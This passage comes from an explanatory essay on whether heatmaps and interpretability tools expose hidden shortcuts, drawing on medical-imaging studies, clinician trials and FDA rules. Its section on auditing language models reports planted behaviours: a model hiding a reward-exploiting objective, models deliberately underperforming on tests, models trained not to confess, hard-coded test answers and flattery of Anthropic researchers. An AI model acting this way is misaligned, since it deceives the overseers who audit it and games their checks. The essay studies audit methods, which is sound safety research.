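| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals where it was trained. Unequal rates made it score higher at those hospitals and lower in Indiana. The Indiana data had only 39 pneumonia cases, so those scores are imprecise, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the network used a shortcut.

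Heatmaps played a smaller part in this discovery than people sometimes suppose. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Because these maps explain the hospital network, they show that the token can identify the hospital but don't show whether the pneumonia network used it.

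Parts of the image away from the token also identified the X-ray's source. The maps had a grid of 49 cells, and on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues had to subtract each map's average to make the token stand out, so the maps became readable only after the signal present everywhere was removed.

Another network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department ones without error. The researchers had not known to look for a difference between the two sets, but it was obvious when they later went through the images by hand. The emergency department's scanners came from another manufacturer, and the hospital had stored their images with inverted colours, so air looked white.

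### Markers, arrows and shoulders

In early 2020, many groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt these networks in the usual way, with 408 positive images from an online collection, taken largely from figures in scientific papers, and negative images from the NIH. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

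The networks did very well on new images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia. Networks trained on the Valencian data had a similar drop on outside images, even though their positive and negative training images came from the same region.

Heatmaps did help in this case. DeGrave and colleagues used expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images so that the map doesn't depend on one arbitrary baseline. Some maps were bright over the lungs, but others were bright over left-right markers, arrows, the edges of the image or the diaphragm, none of which radiologists normally use to assess COVID-19.

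The researchers then tested these suspicions by editing images. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, which raised the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image about a million-fold and cut them for the positive image by a factor of almost 300. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these swaps raised the negative image's odds by more, and none lowered the positive image's odds by as much. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the predicted odds.

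The swap is much better evidence than the map, although it involved only one pair of images. The map suggested what to swap. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that, in the published version of the study, the researchers audited hundreds of networks with this combination of maps, generated images and manual edits.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanations should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their argument is good because testing at new hospitals can miss shortcuts too. Networks tested at hospitals they hadn't trained on could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. If either is correlated with COVID-19 at both the old and new hospitals, a network can use it and still pass the external test.

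However, the conditions made the shortcut easier to detect. The researchers already suspected one because performance had collapsed, and they knew of the pneumonia study. Markers and arrows are also separate objects that obviously have nothing to do with lungs.

### Planted tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, removed those advantages. They planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs, and asked whether explanations would expose them to someone who didn't know about them. In the hand X-rays, the task was to estimate bone age, and the shortcut always indicated the youngest group. The shortcut was a small "MGH" hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

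They checked that each network had learned its shortcut by adding the shortcut signal to images the network had placed in other groups. They counted a network as faulty if this moved more than 85% of those images into the group linked to the shortcut, and as clean if none of the signals moved more than 10%.

When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at tagged images, the heatmaps usually highlighted it, for clean networks as well as faulty ones. The table shows how similar the maps were to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, measured by SSIM, where 1 is a perfect match.

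| Method | Hand: faulty / clean | Knee: faulty / clean | Dogs: faulty / clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the gradient maps of the clean network matched the tag better than those of the faulty network. An engineer who sees a bright tag on a network's maps therefore can't conclude that the network relies on the tag. Comparing the maps with those of a clean network might help, but an engineer who had a network known to be clean would use it instead of the suspect one.

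An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. A faithful map of such an image can't highlight the shortcut, because it isn't there. For three of the four methods, the SSIM between the maps of faulty and clean networks on untagged hand X-rays was 0.35 to 0.39. Adebayo and colleagues' rule of thumb counts that as a weak resemblance, so the maps did differ, but the difference might not alert anyone. Arun and colleagues had found that retraining alone can change a network's maps this much. Comparing two clean networks would show how much of the difference is due to the tag. For guided backpropagation, the fourth method, the SSIM was 0.75, which fits the evidence that its maps depend little on a network's upper layers.

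No heatmap method reliably revealed the blurred background, even to people who knew about it.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defines. Such concepts are closer than heatmaps to the features that researchers look for in language models. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them, and it gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. It was less successful at detecting the blur, even when they tested for it. When they tested only for ordinary clinical concepts, the results for faulty and clean networks did not differ significantly.

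In a final experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew that the classifier might rely on a shortcut. The table gives the median ratings, including those for influence functions, which show the training images that most affected a prediction.

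| Explanation shown | Not warned: clean / faulty | Warned: clean / faulty |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 / 3 | 4 / 3 |
| TCAV | 4 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 / 4 | 3 / 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked for people without a warning, since no median rating amounted to a rejection. That is a little harsh, because unwarned people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations rated the faulty classifier a point lower than the clean one, so the explanations seem to have made them less confident. But a rating of 3 would probably not stop anyone from deploying a model. The participants were rating classifiers of dog breeds, but other experiments have tested how clinicians respond to biased models.

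*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. The two positions are compatible if the explanations of faulty and clean models differ in ways that a statistical comparison can detect but a person would miss. That would help a researcher with many models to compare much more than a hospital with one. People can also manipulate explanations to mislead, so a method that works on accidental faults may still fail against an adversary.

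### Why a diffuse signal leaves no mark

Blur is hard to detect from a heatmap partly because a heatmap gives each pixel a score, while blur depends on how neighbouring pixels differ. A bright patch over the background would show where the network found its evidence, but not that the evidence was the blur.

This problem is worse when a signal covers the whole image, because the map divides the signal's contribution among all the pixels. Suppose a network's score for pneumonia is 4 points above its baseline. Three points come from the image's overall contrast, which differs between two hospitals, and one comes from a patch of disease. The image has 50,000 pixels and the patch covers 500. A perfectly accurate map, whose scores add up to 4, would spread the three points evenly, giving each pixel 0.00006. Pixels in the diseased patch would each get another 0.002, making them about 34 times as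 bright as the rest.

The patch would look bright on the heatmap, and the rest of the image would look blank. A radiologist would think the network had found the disease, although three-quarters of the score came from the shortcut. The map in this example is entirely faithful, so a better attribution method wouldn't help. Adding up the scores outside the patch would reveal the problem, but people looking at heatmaps don't usually do that.

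This kind of shortcut exists in real data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that are each trained to detect one kind of difference between the positive and negative images in a dataset. In COVIDx, a widely available collection of COVID-19 X-rays, the networks could separate the two groups by sharpness and by contrast. They detected neither shortcut in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. This approach tests the data directly, so nobody has to notice a pattern in a heatmap. But each network can detect only the shortcut it was designed to find, so a clean result from all of them doesn't rule out shortcuts the designers didn't consider.

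A clean heatmap is weak evidence that a network has no shortcut. A network that uses one can still produce a clean heatmap if the cue was absent from the images inspected, was too diffuse to notice, or overlapped with the abnormality, as a plaster cast does with a fracture.

### Auditing language models with planted behaviours

Researchers test audits of language models in a similar way, by planting a fault and asking others to find it. In these exercises, called auditing games, the auditors don't know what the fault is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier ones. In a 2025 game run by Anthropic researchers, the model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the way it was rewarded, and had also learned to conceal this. Three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective. In another 2025 game, some models deliberately did badly on tests, and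 auditors who could only talk to the models couldn't identify which ones.

The Anthropic result is encouraging because the auditors succeeded without knowing what to look for. However, three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%. The result also doesn't isolate the value of looking inside the model. The same study introduced a technique that requires no internal access, in which the auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to withhold information in its own replies may reveal it in the user's message.

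AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat an audit many times and compare tools. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The behaviours included flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Some copies learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each copy not to confess, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

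The auditing agent was based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target and had one extra tool in each condition. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. Each combination of target model and tool had 16 runs.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another language model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, without the chat format. Two similar tools that also used only the target's inputs and outputs reached 53.2% and 51.6%. None of the tools that used the target's internal activations did as well, and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of target.

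The tools' effect varied widely between target models, which the average does not show. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. Even the best tool, which succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, had an implied success rate of only about 31% on models trained on conversations.

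A sparse autoencoder clearly helped in one case. A model expressed scepticism of AI regulation when specific legislation came up, and the agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model. With the autoencoder, the agent saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. But it succeeded in 15 runs with either of two tools that needed no internal access.

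Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The autoencoder found a directly relevant feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents saw it but then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Like the participants in the dog-breed study, they had relevant evidence but didn't know what it was evidence of.

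A third model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No internal tool helped find this behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their autoencoder on 50 general prompts, and if none of these appeared to come from an Anthropic researcher, there was no reason to expect the behaviour to show up in the activations. Inspecting heatmaps of untagged X-rays has the same problem. When the agent made the model write users' messages, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

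Some tools also caused false alarms. One tool added a direction to the target model's activations to try to make it more honest. The altered models often produced false confessions of misbehaviour, and the agent followed these leads. Its success rate fell to 22.3%, well below its rate with chat alone.

These results are a fair test of the tools as they stood, but they may understate how useful internal access can be. Sheshadri and colleagues note that a stronger agent might make better use of the same evidence, and that more work on presenting the tools' output would probably help. For instance, the agent, rather than the autoencoder, was responsible for the failure to use the programming feature.

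### Finding a fault and ruling one out

An auditor looking for a fault needs to succeed only once, and can then confirm the finding with a direct test. Once DeGrave and colleagues had tested their finding by swapping the markers, it no longer mattered whether their heatmaps were reliable in general. But if the goal is to show that a model has no serious fault, there is no finding to confirm, and the auditor must rely on the audit's detection rate.

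AuditBench measures something close to this rate, but only for its own 14 behaviours, and a developer would need to know the rate for faults that nobody has listed. Every model in the benchmark also has a planted behaviour, and the agent always has to make ten guesses, so the success rates don't show how often an audit of a clean model would produce a false alarm. Adebayo and colleagues included clean networks in their comparison, which is how they discovered that heatmaps highlight tags the network doesn't use.

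Repeating an audit may not help much, because each run may miss the same faults. If every run had an independent 58% chance of finding any given fault, five runs would miss it only about 1% of the time. But if the tool always found the same 58% of faults, any number of runs would miss the other 42%. AuditBench's results fall between these two cases. By chatting, the agent found one model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs across the four versions, but it rarely found the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers.

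Rare triggers make faults harder to find. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a thousand, a test of 1,000 random prompts has a 37% chance of missing the misbehaviour, and it takes about 3,000 prompts to reduce that chance to 5%. Someone also has to recognise the misbehaviour when it appears. Looking inside the model is appealing because it might reveal a mechanism before anything triggers it. The experiments with tags and with general prompts show that it may not, since most tools detect only what is active on the inputs they receive.

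Planted faults could still support a limited claim of safety. A developer could plant many different faults in copies of the model it wants to release, mix in some clean copies, and have auditors examine them all without knowing which are which. But this would take a large number of faults. Even if an audit found the behaviour in all 56 AuditBench models, and these were a random sample of the relevant faults, the result would establish only that the audit detects at least about 95% of such faults, at the usual level of confidence. Each of the 14 behaviours appears in four models, so if we count behaviours rather than models as the sample, that minimum falls to about 81%. Establishing a rate of at least 99% would take around 300 different faults, all of them detected.

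The planted faults would also have to resemble natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the faults they planted may be too easy to find, because narrow training changes a small and readable part of the model, while a fault that emerges in ordinary training may be spread more widely through it.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, show that the training method can also make a planted fault harder to find. They took 80 small models that earlier researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as when to recommend buying a car, and retrained each with a gentler method. The original models had become noticeably worse at ordinary conversation, and the retrained ones recovered much of this ability. In the models that recovered most, the logit lens, a tool that translates activations halfway through the network into words, also improved most at revealing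 the rule. In another 19 models, the lens worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge.

The same researchers planted three biases in models that answer medical questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, treating young patients more aggressively and giving Asian patients lower doses. They confirmed each bias with pairs of case descriptions that differed only in the relevant detail, such as the patient's gender. An auditor who suspects one of these biases can run that comparison without access to the model's internals. When an AI agent had to find the biases without being told what they were, its success again varied with how much the training had damaged the model. The detection rate for planted faults could therefore overstate or understate the rate for faults that arise naturally, and a developer would need to know which before using it in a claim of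 safety.

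## How heatmaps change clinicians' decisions

An explanation can prevent a mistake only if its reader understands it and acts on it. Clinicians who use diagnostic software are prone to automation bias, which means accepting a computer's output too readily, sometimes over their own better judgement. The hope, also expressed in American regulatory guidance, is that heatmaps will counter this bias by letting clinicians see when a model has gone wrong.

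Doctors are often right to follow a computer's advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that software marking possible growths during a colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. But readers did much worse in experiments where the AI's suggestions were wrong, and wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. The evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence of benefit because it comes from single studies or studies with limited designs.

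### Heatmaps that gave the fault away

In 2022 and early 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a biased model. Their participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each saw descriptions of nine real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause.

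Clinicians assessed the first two cases without AI, and their baseline accuracy was 73.0%. Six cases came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The last case came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models as giving patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as bone density, rather than the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these heatmaps obvious and expected participants to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly.

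The table shows the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Each clinician made nine assessments with the biased models, so a loss of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake per clinician. Most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have.

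With heatmaps the loss was 2.3 points smaller (the figures in the table are rounded), which is not a statistically significant difference. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have made the loss slightly larger or prevented nearly two-thirds of it. The experiment therefore can't rule out a protective effect, but clinicians who saw heatmaps still did clearly worse than they had without any AI.

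The baseline cases always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparisons with the baseline. Neither should affect the comparison between clinicians with and without heatmaps, because clinicians were randomly assigned to see them or not.

Unlike in the randomisation and localisation tests, the heatmap here correctly showed what was misleading the model, but clinicians still followed the model's prediction. The results don't show why. Some clinicians may never have looked closely at the heatmap. Others may have seen the highlighted bones without realising that they were a reason to distrust the prediction, or may have assumed that the model was using a real connection they didn't know about. Jabbour says that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

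Results might be somewhat better elsewhere, because the participants were young, with a median age of 34, and answered a web survey with no patient at stake. They were also clinicians who make treatment decisions rather than radiologists, who might have read the heatmaps better. But the participants could check the model against each patient's symptoms and test results, which is more independent evidence than many users of an explanation have.

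### Boxes and example images

Another experiment in 2022 compared two kinds of explanation. The participants were 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a fictitious AI assistant, which the researchers described as about as good as an expert. The advice was right for six of the X-rays and wrong for two.

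One group saw boxes around the regions that supposedly supported the advice, and the other saw the patient's X-ray next to a typical example of the suggested diagnosis. The table shows the physicians' accuracy and the average time they spent on the advice.

| Advice | Boxes | Example image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8%, 19.0 seconds | 85.3%, 22.7 seconds |
| Incorrect | 23.6%, 19.6 seconds | 26.1%, 23.5 seconds |

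The boxes had a statistically significant advantage when the AI's advice was correct. Their small disadvantage when the advice was incorrect was not significant, but the experiment had little power to detect one. If every reading is treated as independent, physicians given incorrect advice could plausibly have done anywhere from about 11 points worse to 6 points better with boxes than with example images. The difference also varied by case. When the AI missed a dislocated joint and suggested a pleural plaque (a thickened patch on the lining of the lung), 3 of 23 physicians with boxes gave the right answer, compared with 9 of 30 with example images. When it mistook a rib fracture for a nodule, 6 of 27 with boxes were right, compared with 2 of 31 with example images.

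On these figures a hospital should prefer boxes to example images. If $p$ is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the average gain from boxes is

$$7.5\,p - 2.5\,(1-p)$$

percentage points, which is positive whenever the AI is right more than a quarter of the time. But an average of this kind hides the cases in which the AI is wrong, and those are the cases in which a safeguard has to work.

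The researchers also measured "simple trust", their term for reliance without verification. It is roughly how closely a physician's final answer agrees with the advice, divided by the time spent considering it. A physician who fully agrees after 10 seconds scores 10% per second, one who fully agrees after 40 seconds scores 2.5%, and one who fully rejects the advice after 10 seconds scores −10%. Physicians shown boxes scored higher than those shown example images, by about the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong.

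This supports the worry that boxes encourage people to agree without checking, but the measure can't distinguish that from checking faster because a box shows where to look. Physicians also spent almost exactly as long on wrong advice as on right advice, which is more telling. If the boxes had helped them notice errors, they would probably have slowed down when something looked odd.

Three radiologists made the experiment's explanations by hand, drawing tighter boxes when the invented AI was more confident. Real heatmaps often miss the disease, as Arun and colleagues and Saporta and colleagues found, so the benefit with correct advice may be smaller in practice. The experiment also had no group without explanations, and physicians did not record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so it can't show whether boxes increase reliance compared with a bare prediction, or how many physicians would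 have been wrong anyway. Even with correct advice, only 46% of physicians with example images and 64% of those with boxes identified the rib fracture.

The type of explanation changed physicians' accuracy and speed but had no significant effect on how useful they found the advice or how confident they felt. Asking users whether an explanation influenced them may therefore not be a good way to find out.

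### What a heatmap adds to a prediction

A clinician who sees a prediction and a heatmap together may be influenced by either, so researchers can separate the two effects by showing the heatmap in a later step. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, did this with 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, 29 of whom finished the study. For each of 25 brain scans, the neurosurgeons decided whether the tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of glioma, or a lower-grade glioma. They answered first on their own, then after seeing the AI's prediction, and finally after seeing a heatmap.

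Surgeons averaged 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and the heatmap. Only the prediction made a significant difference. The heatmap's 0.8-point gain amounts to one additional correct answer for every five surgeons.

Jin and colleagues compared 16 heatmap methods by how truthfully each reflected the model's decisions, and chose SmoothGrad because it came out best. SmoothGrad has done poorly in other tests, which shows that such rankings depend on the model and the measure. In their study, they found that SmoothGrad's heatmaps still gave no explicit reasons or descriptions of clinical features that could help a surgeon recognise a wrong prediction.

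The surgeons improved mainly by moving towards the AI's answers. They changed their answers only when they disagreed with it, and their average accuracy ended up close to the AI's 88.0% on these scans. To do much better, they would have had to reject its three wrong predictions while accepting most of the right ones.

How convincing a heatmap looked was not a reliable guide to whether the prediction was correct. In two examples from Jin and colleagues, surgeons gave the heatmap for a correct prediction an average rating of 3.1 out of 10 and the heatmap for an incorrect one 6.7. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations and note a possible problem with the second scan's official diagnosis, so the pair shows only that such a mismatch can occur.

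The order of the steps made the heatmap less likely to change the surgeons' answers. They had already answered twice when it appeared, and some may not have wanted to change their minds again. But an explanation meant to catch errors has to be able to change a decision that the prediction has already influenced.

### How accuracy can rise without better judgement

An explanation can improve average accuracy even if it contains no information about whether the advice is right. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a doctor accepts 80% of its advice, regardless of whether it is right, and decides the rest alone, with 50% accuracy. The doctor accepts 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones, and gets 10 of the other 20 cases right, for a total of 82 correct.

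A heatmap could lead the doctor to accept 90% of the advice just by making it look more authoritative. The doctor would then accept 81 right answers and 9 wrong ones, and get 5 of the other 10 cases right. Accuracy would rise from 82% to 86%, and the number of AI errors the doctor accepts would rise from 8 to 9.

To tell increased trust apart from better judgement, researchers need to report how often clinicians accept right advice and wrong advice separately. A useful explanation should make clinicians reject more of the wrong advice without rejecting much more of the right advice. If acceptance rises for both, the explanation has only increased trust.

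Jabbour's results with the standard model fit either account. Clinicians gained 4.4 points with heatmaps and 2.9 without, but the two confidence intervals overlap widely, and a little extra trust in a mostly accurate model could explain the difference. The results with the biased model are more informative because extra trust in that model would have done harm. The heatmaps didn't noticeably increase the harm, which counts against the idea that they simply made every prediction more persuasive.

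Some studies that report a benefit can't distinguish the two accounts. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the advice was correct, so a participant who agreed with all of it would have scored perfectly. The paper acknowledges that wrong advice could impair people's performance.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, report that AI feedback helped in a study that did include wrong advice. They recruited 40 radiographers and 54 students, who each examined three of 21 sets of arm or hand X-rays. Participants judged each image first without AI feedback and then with a heatmap, before seeing the model's diagnosis with a confidence percentage. The feedback improved accuracy except when the AI was wrong or when students were examining abnormal X-rays.

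Those exceptions make up a large share of the cases, because the AI was right on only 12 of the 21 sets. A rule that calls every X-ray normal would have scored the same. So the feedback failed to help on nearly half of the sets, and students did not benefit on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. Each heatmap also came with another look at the image, which may improve accuracy by itself. In the study's favour, participants saw the heatmap before the diagnosis, so the diagnosis could not have swayed their response to it. Their trust in the AI also fell during the study, which was sensible given how often it was wrong.

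### Trust, accuracy and safety across 51 studies

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which people evaluated explanations of medical images. Heatmaps and similar attribution methods appeared in 37 of them. The table shows the results of studies that measured an outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
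|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Safety here means that explanations reduce the risk of clinicians uncritically accepting a wrong prediction. Only six studies tested this directly, and they don't include Jabbour's experiment or the one with hand-drawn boxes. In one of the two studies with negative results, ten clinicians went along with the AI in 86% of cases, even when researchers had deliberately included misclassified ones.

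The row for decisions in Ud Din and colleagues' review looks more favourable to explanations than it should. They cite the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example of a positive effect, but 5.2 of those 6 points came from the prediction and only 0.8 from the heatmap. They describe that result correctly elsewhere in the review. If other studies in the row also compared AI plus an explanation with no AI, the 23 positive results overstate what explanations contribute.

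The studies are also small, with a median of 10 participants. According to the review, about 60% of them have a high risk of bias and eight have a low risk. In one of those eight, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases with increasingly detailed explanations, and they were less accurate with the added detail than with the AI's simplest output.

Two experiments outside the main review address automation bias more directly. In a 2023 study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps, with or without numerical descriptions, did not make them rely less on the AI's wrong suggestions. A 2024 eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues found that physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe. That fits the steady 19 seconds physicians spent on advice with boxes, and suggests that some warnings fail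 because nobody examines them closely.

Ud Din and colleagues are more hopeful about explanations that make clinicians compare alternatives. One design shows evidence for and against a diagnosis, and it improved accuracy and made trust more appropriate among ten clinicians. Another shows similar past cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% among 16 clinicians. Both ideas are promising but have little data behind them. The largest study supporting this type of explanation had 118 participants, none of them medical experts, and measured understanding, trust and satisfaction. Among the 220 physicians, an example image led to lower accuracy than a box when the AI's advice was correct and had no significant advantage when the advice was wrong. However, the image illustrated only the AI's suggestion, so it gave physicians no competing diagnosis to consider.

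### What radiologists believe heatmaps show

Interviews help explain why people value heatmaps more than the experiments seem to justify. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*. All the radiologists had used AI for chest X-rays daily for about four years. One said the heatmap "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw".

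A heatmap alone doesn't establish what an AI is looking at. Some methods produce much the same map when the layers that make the decision have random weights, and a highlighted lung doesn't show what the network found there. Even an AI expert with 15 years of experience said that a heatmap "shows what the AI is looking at". Another expert warned that a high confidence score doesn't guarantee that the heatmap is in the right place.

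The interviews also give the best reason not to worry too much about automation bias. Several radiologists said they formed their own opinion of the X-ray before turning on the AI's output, and went back to the image if the AI flagged something unexpected. They had also learned their system's typical errors, such as mistaking a nipple shadow for a lesion. Most interviewees thought doctors more often trust AI too little than too much. The clinicians in the experiments had no prior experience with the systems they were shown, so they may have been easier to mislead.

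But Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong recorded what people said about their habits and did not observe them at work. The physicians who saw boxes or example images noticed no difference in usefulness, even though their accuracy differed. One radiologist in Thailand said that some doctors accept the AI's answer even when it is wrong, because they are afraid to argue with it. Experience teaches people about errors that recur and that somebody eventually discovers, so it offers little help with a rare failure that has not happened yet.

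### Engineers, auditors and AI judges

The people who read features and circuits are mostly researchers and engineers, and there is less evidence about how they use explanations than about how clinicians do. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about tools that show how each variable affects a model's predictions. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

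Many participants in Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed study had trained models themselves, but heatmaps typically didn't lead them to reject the faulty classifier. AI systems make similar mistakes when interpreting evidence. In AuditBench, the auditing agent overlooked a relevant feature and pursued false confessions.

None of these experiments tested safety reviewers, who must decide whether a frontier model is safe enough to release and whose evidence includes a circuit or a set of features. The results from clinicians apply to them only in part. A reviewer may have weeks to study one finding, while the physicians spent about 20 seconds on each piece of advice. A reviewer can also ask for an intervention on the network, which a doctor at a workstation cannot do.

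The reviewer is worse off in other ways. A doctor can compare a heatmap with the X-ray and the patient's symptoms, and often learns later what the patient had. A reviewer who reads that a group of features represents "refusing harmful requests" has no picture of the correct answer to compare that label with. The label is an interpretation by a person or a language model, much like the boxes the radiologists drew, and it can make a finding look clearer than the underlying activations are.

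Jabbour's design would adapt well to this question. Researchers could give reviewers test results for several models, some with planted faults, and randomly assign some reviewers to see circuit findings too. They should make some of the findings misleading, for instance by swapping their labels or taking them from a randomised network. The main outcome would be how often reviewers approve a faulty model with and without the findings. It would also be useful to include a group that sees neither the AI's advice nor its explanation. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* did this by dividing 101 physicians among a control group without advice, a group with a language model's standard output, and two groups with different forms of explanation.

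Finding enough reviewers would be difficult. Jabbour and colleagues needed 457 clinicians to estimate the effect of heatmaps on biased advice to within about 5 percentage points. If 50 reviewers each judged the same number of cases and their answers varied as much, the margin would be about 15 points, so the experiment would detect only a large effect. Having each reviewer assess more models could narrow the margin. Researchers could also repeat the experiment thousands of times with AI reviewers at modest cost, though the results might not apply to human reviewers or to the next version of the AI.

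## How medical device regulators treat explanations

Medical device regulators decide what a company must prove before clinicians can use its software, so they have had to decide how much an explanation counts as evidence. In the United States, an explanation can help exempt some software from review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but software that analyses scans can't get this exemption. Its developers have to show that it performs well, and the FDA treats a highlighted region as one more output to test.

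### An exemption for software that shows its basis

In 2016 the US Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on this law, lists the four criteria software must meet to be excluded. It must not analyse a medical image or a signal from a laboratory test or sensor. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results and practice guidelines. It must support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not have to rely primarily on the software.

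A developer whose software meets the criteria doesn't need the FDA's permission to sell it. An explanation therefore partly replaces a regulator's review. The idea is that a doctor who can check a recommendation will catch the mistakes a regulator would otherwise look for.

The exemption covers only advice to professionals. Software that advises patients still counts as a device, presumably because patients are less able to check the advice.

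The first criterion rules out radiology software, however well it explains its output. One of the FDA's examples of a device is software that detects and highlights abnormalities in an image. In another pair of FDA examples, software takes a radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary with a specific diagnosis for the radiologist to revise. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for this software, but the rules apply if it also analyses the image to produce the findings.

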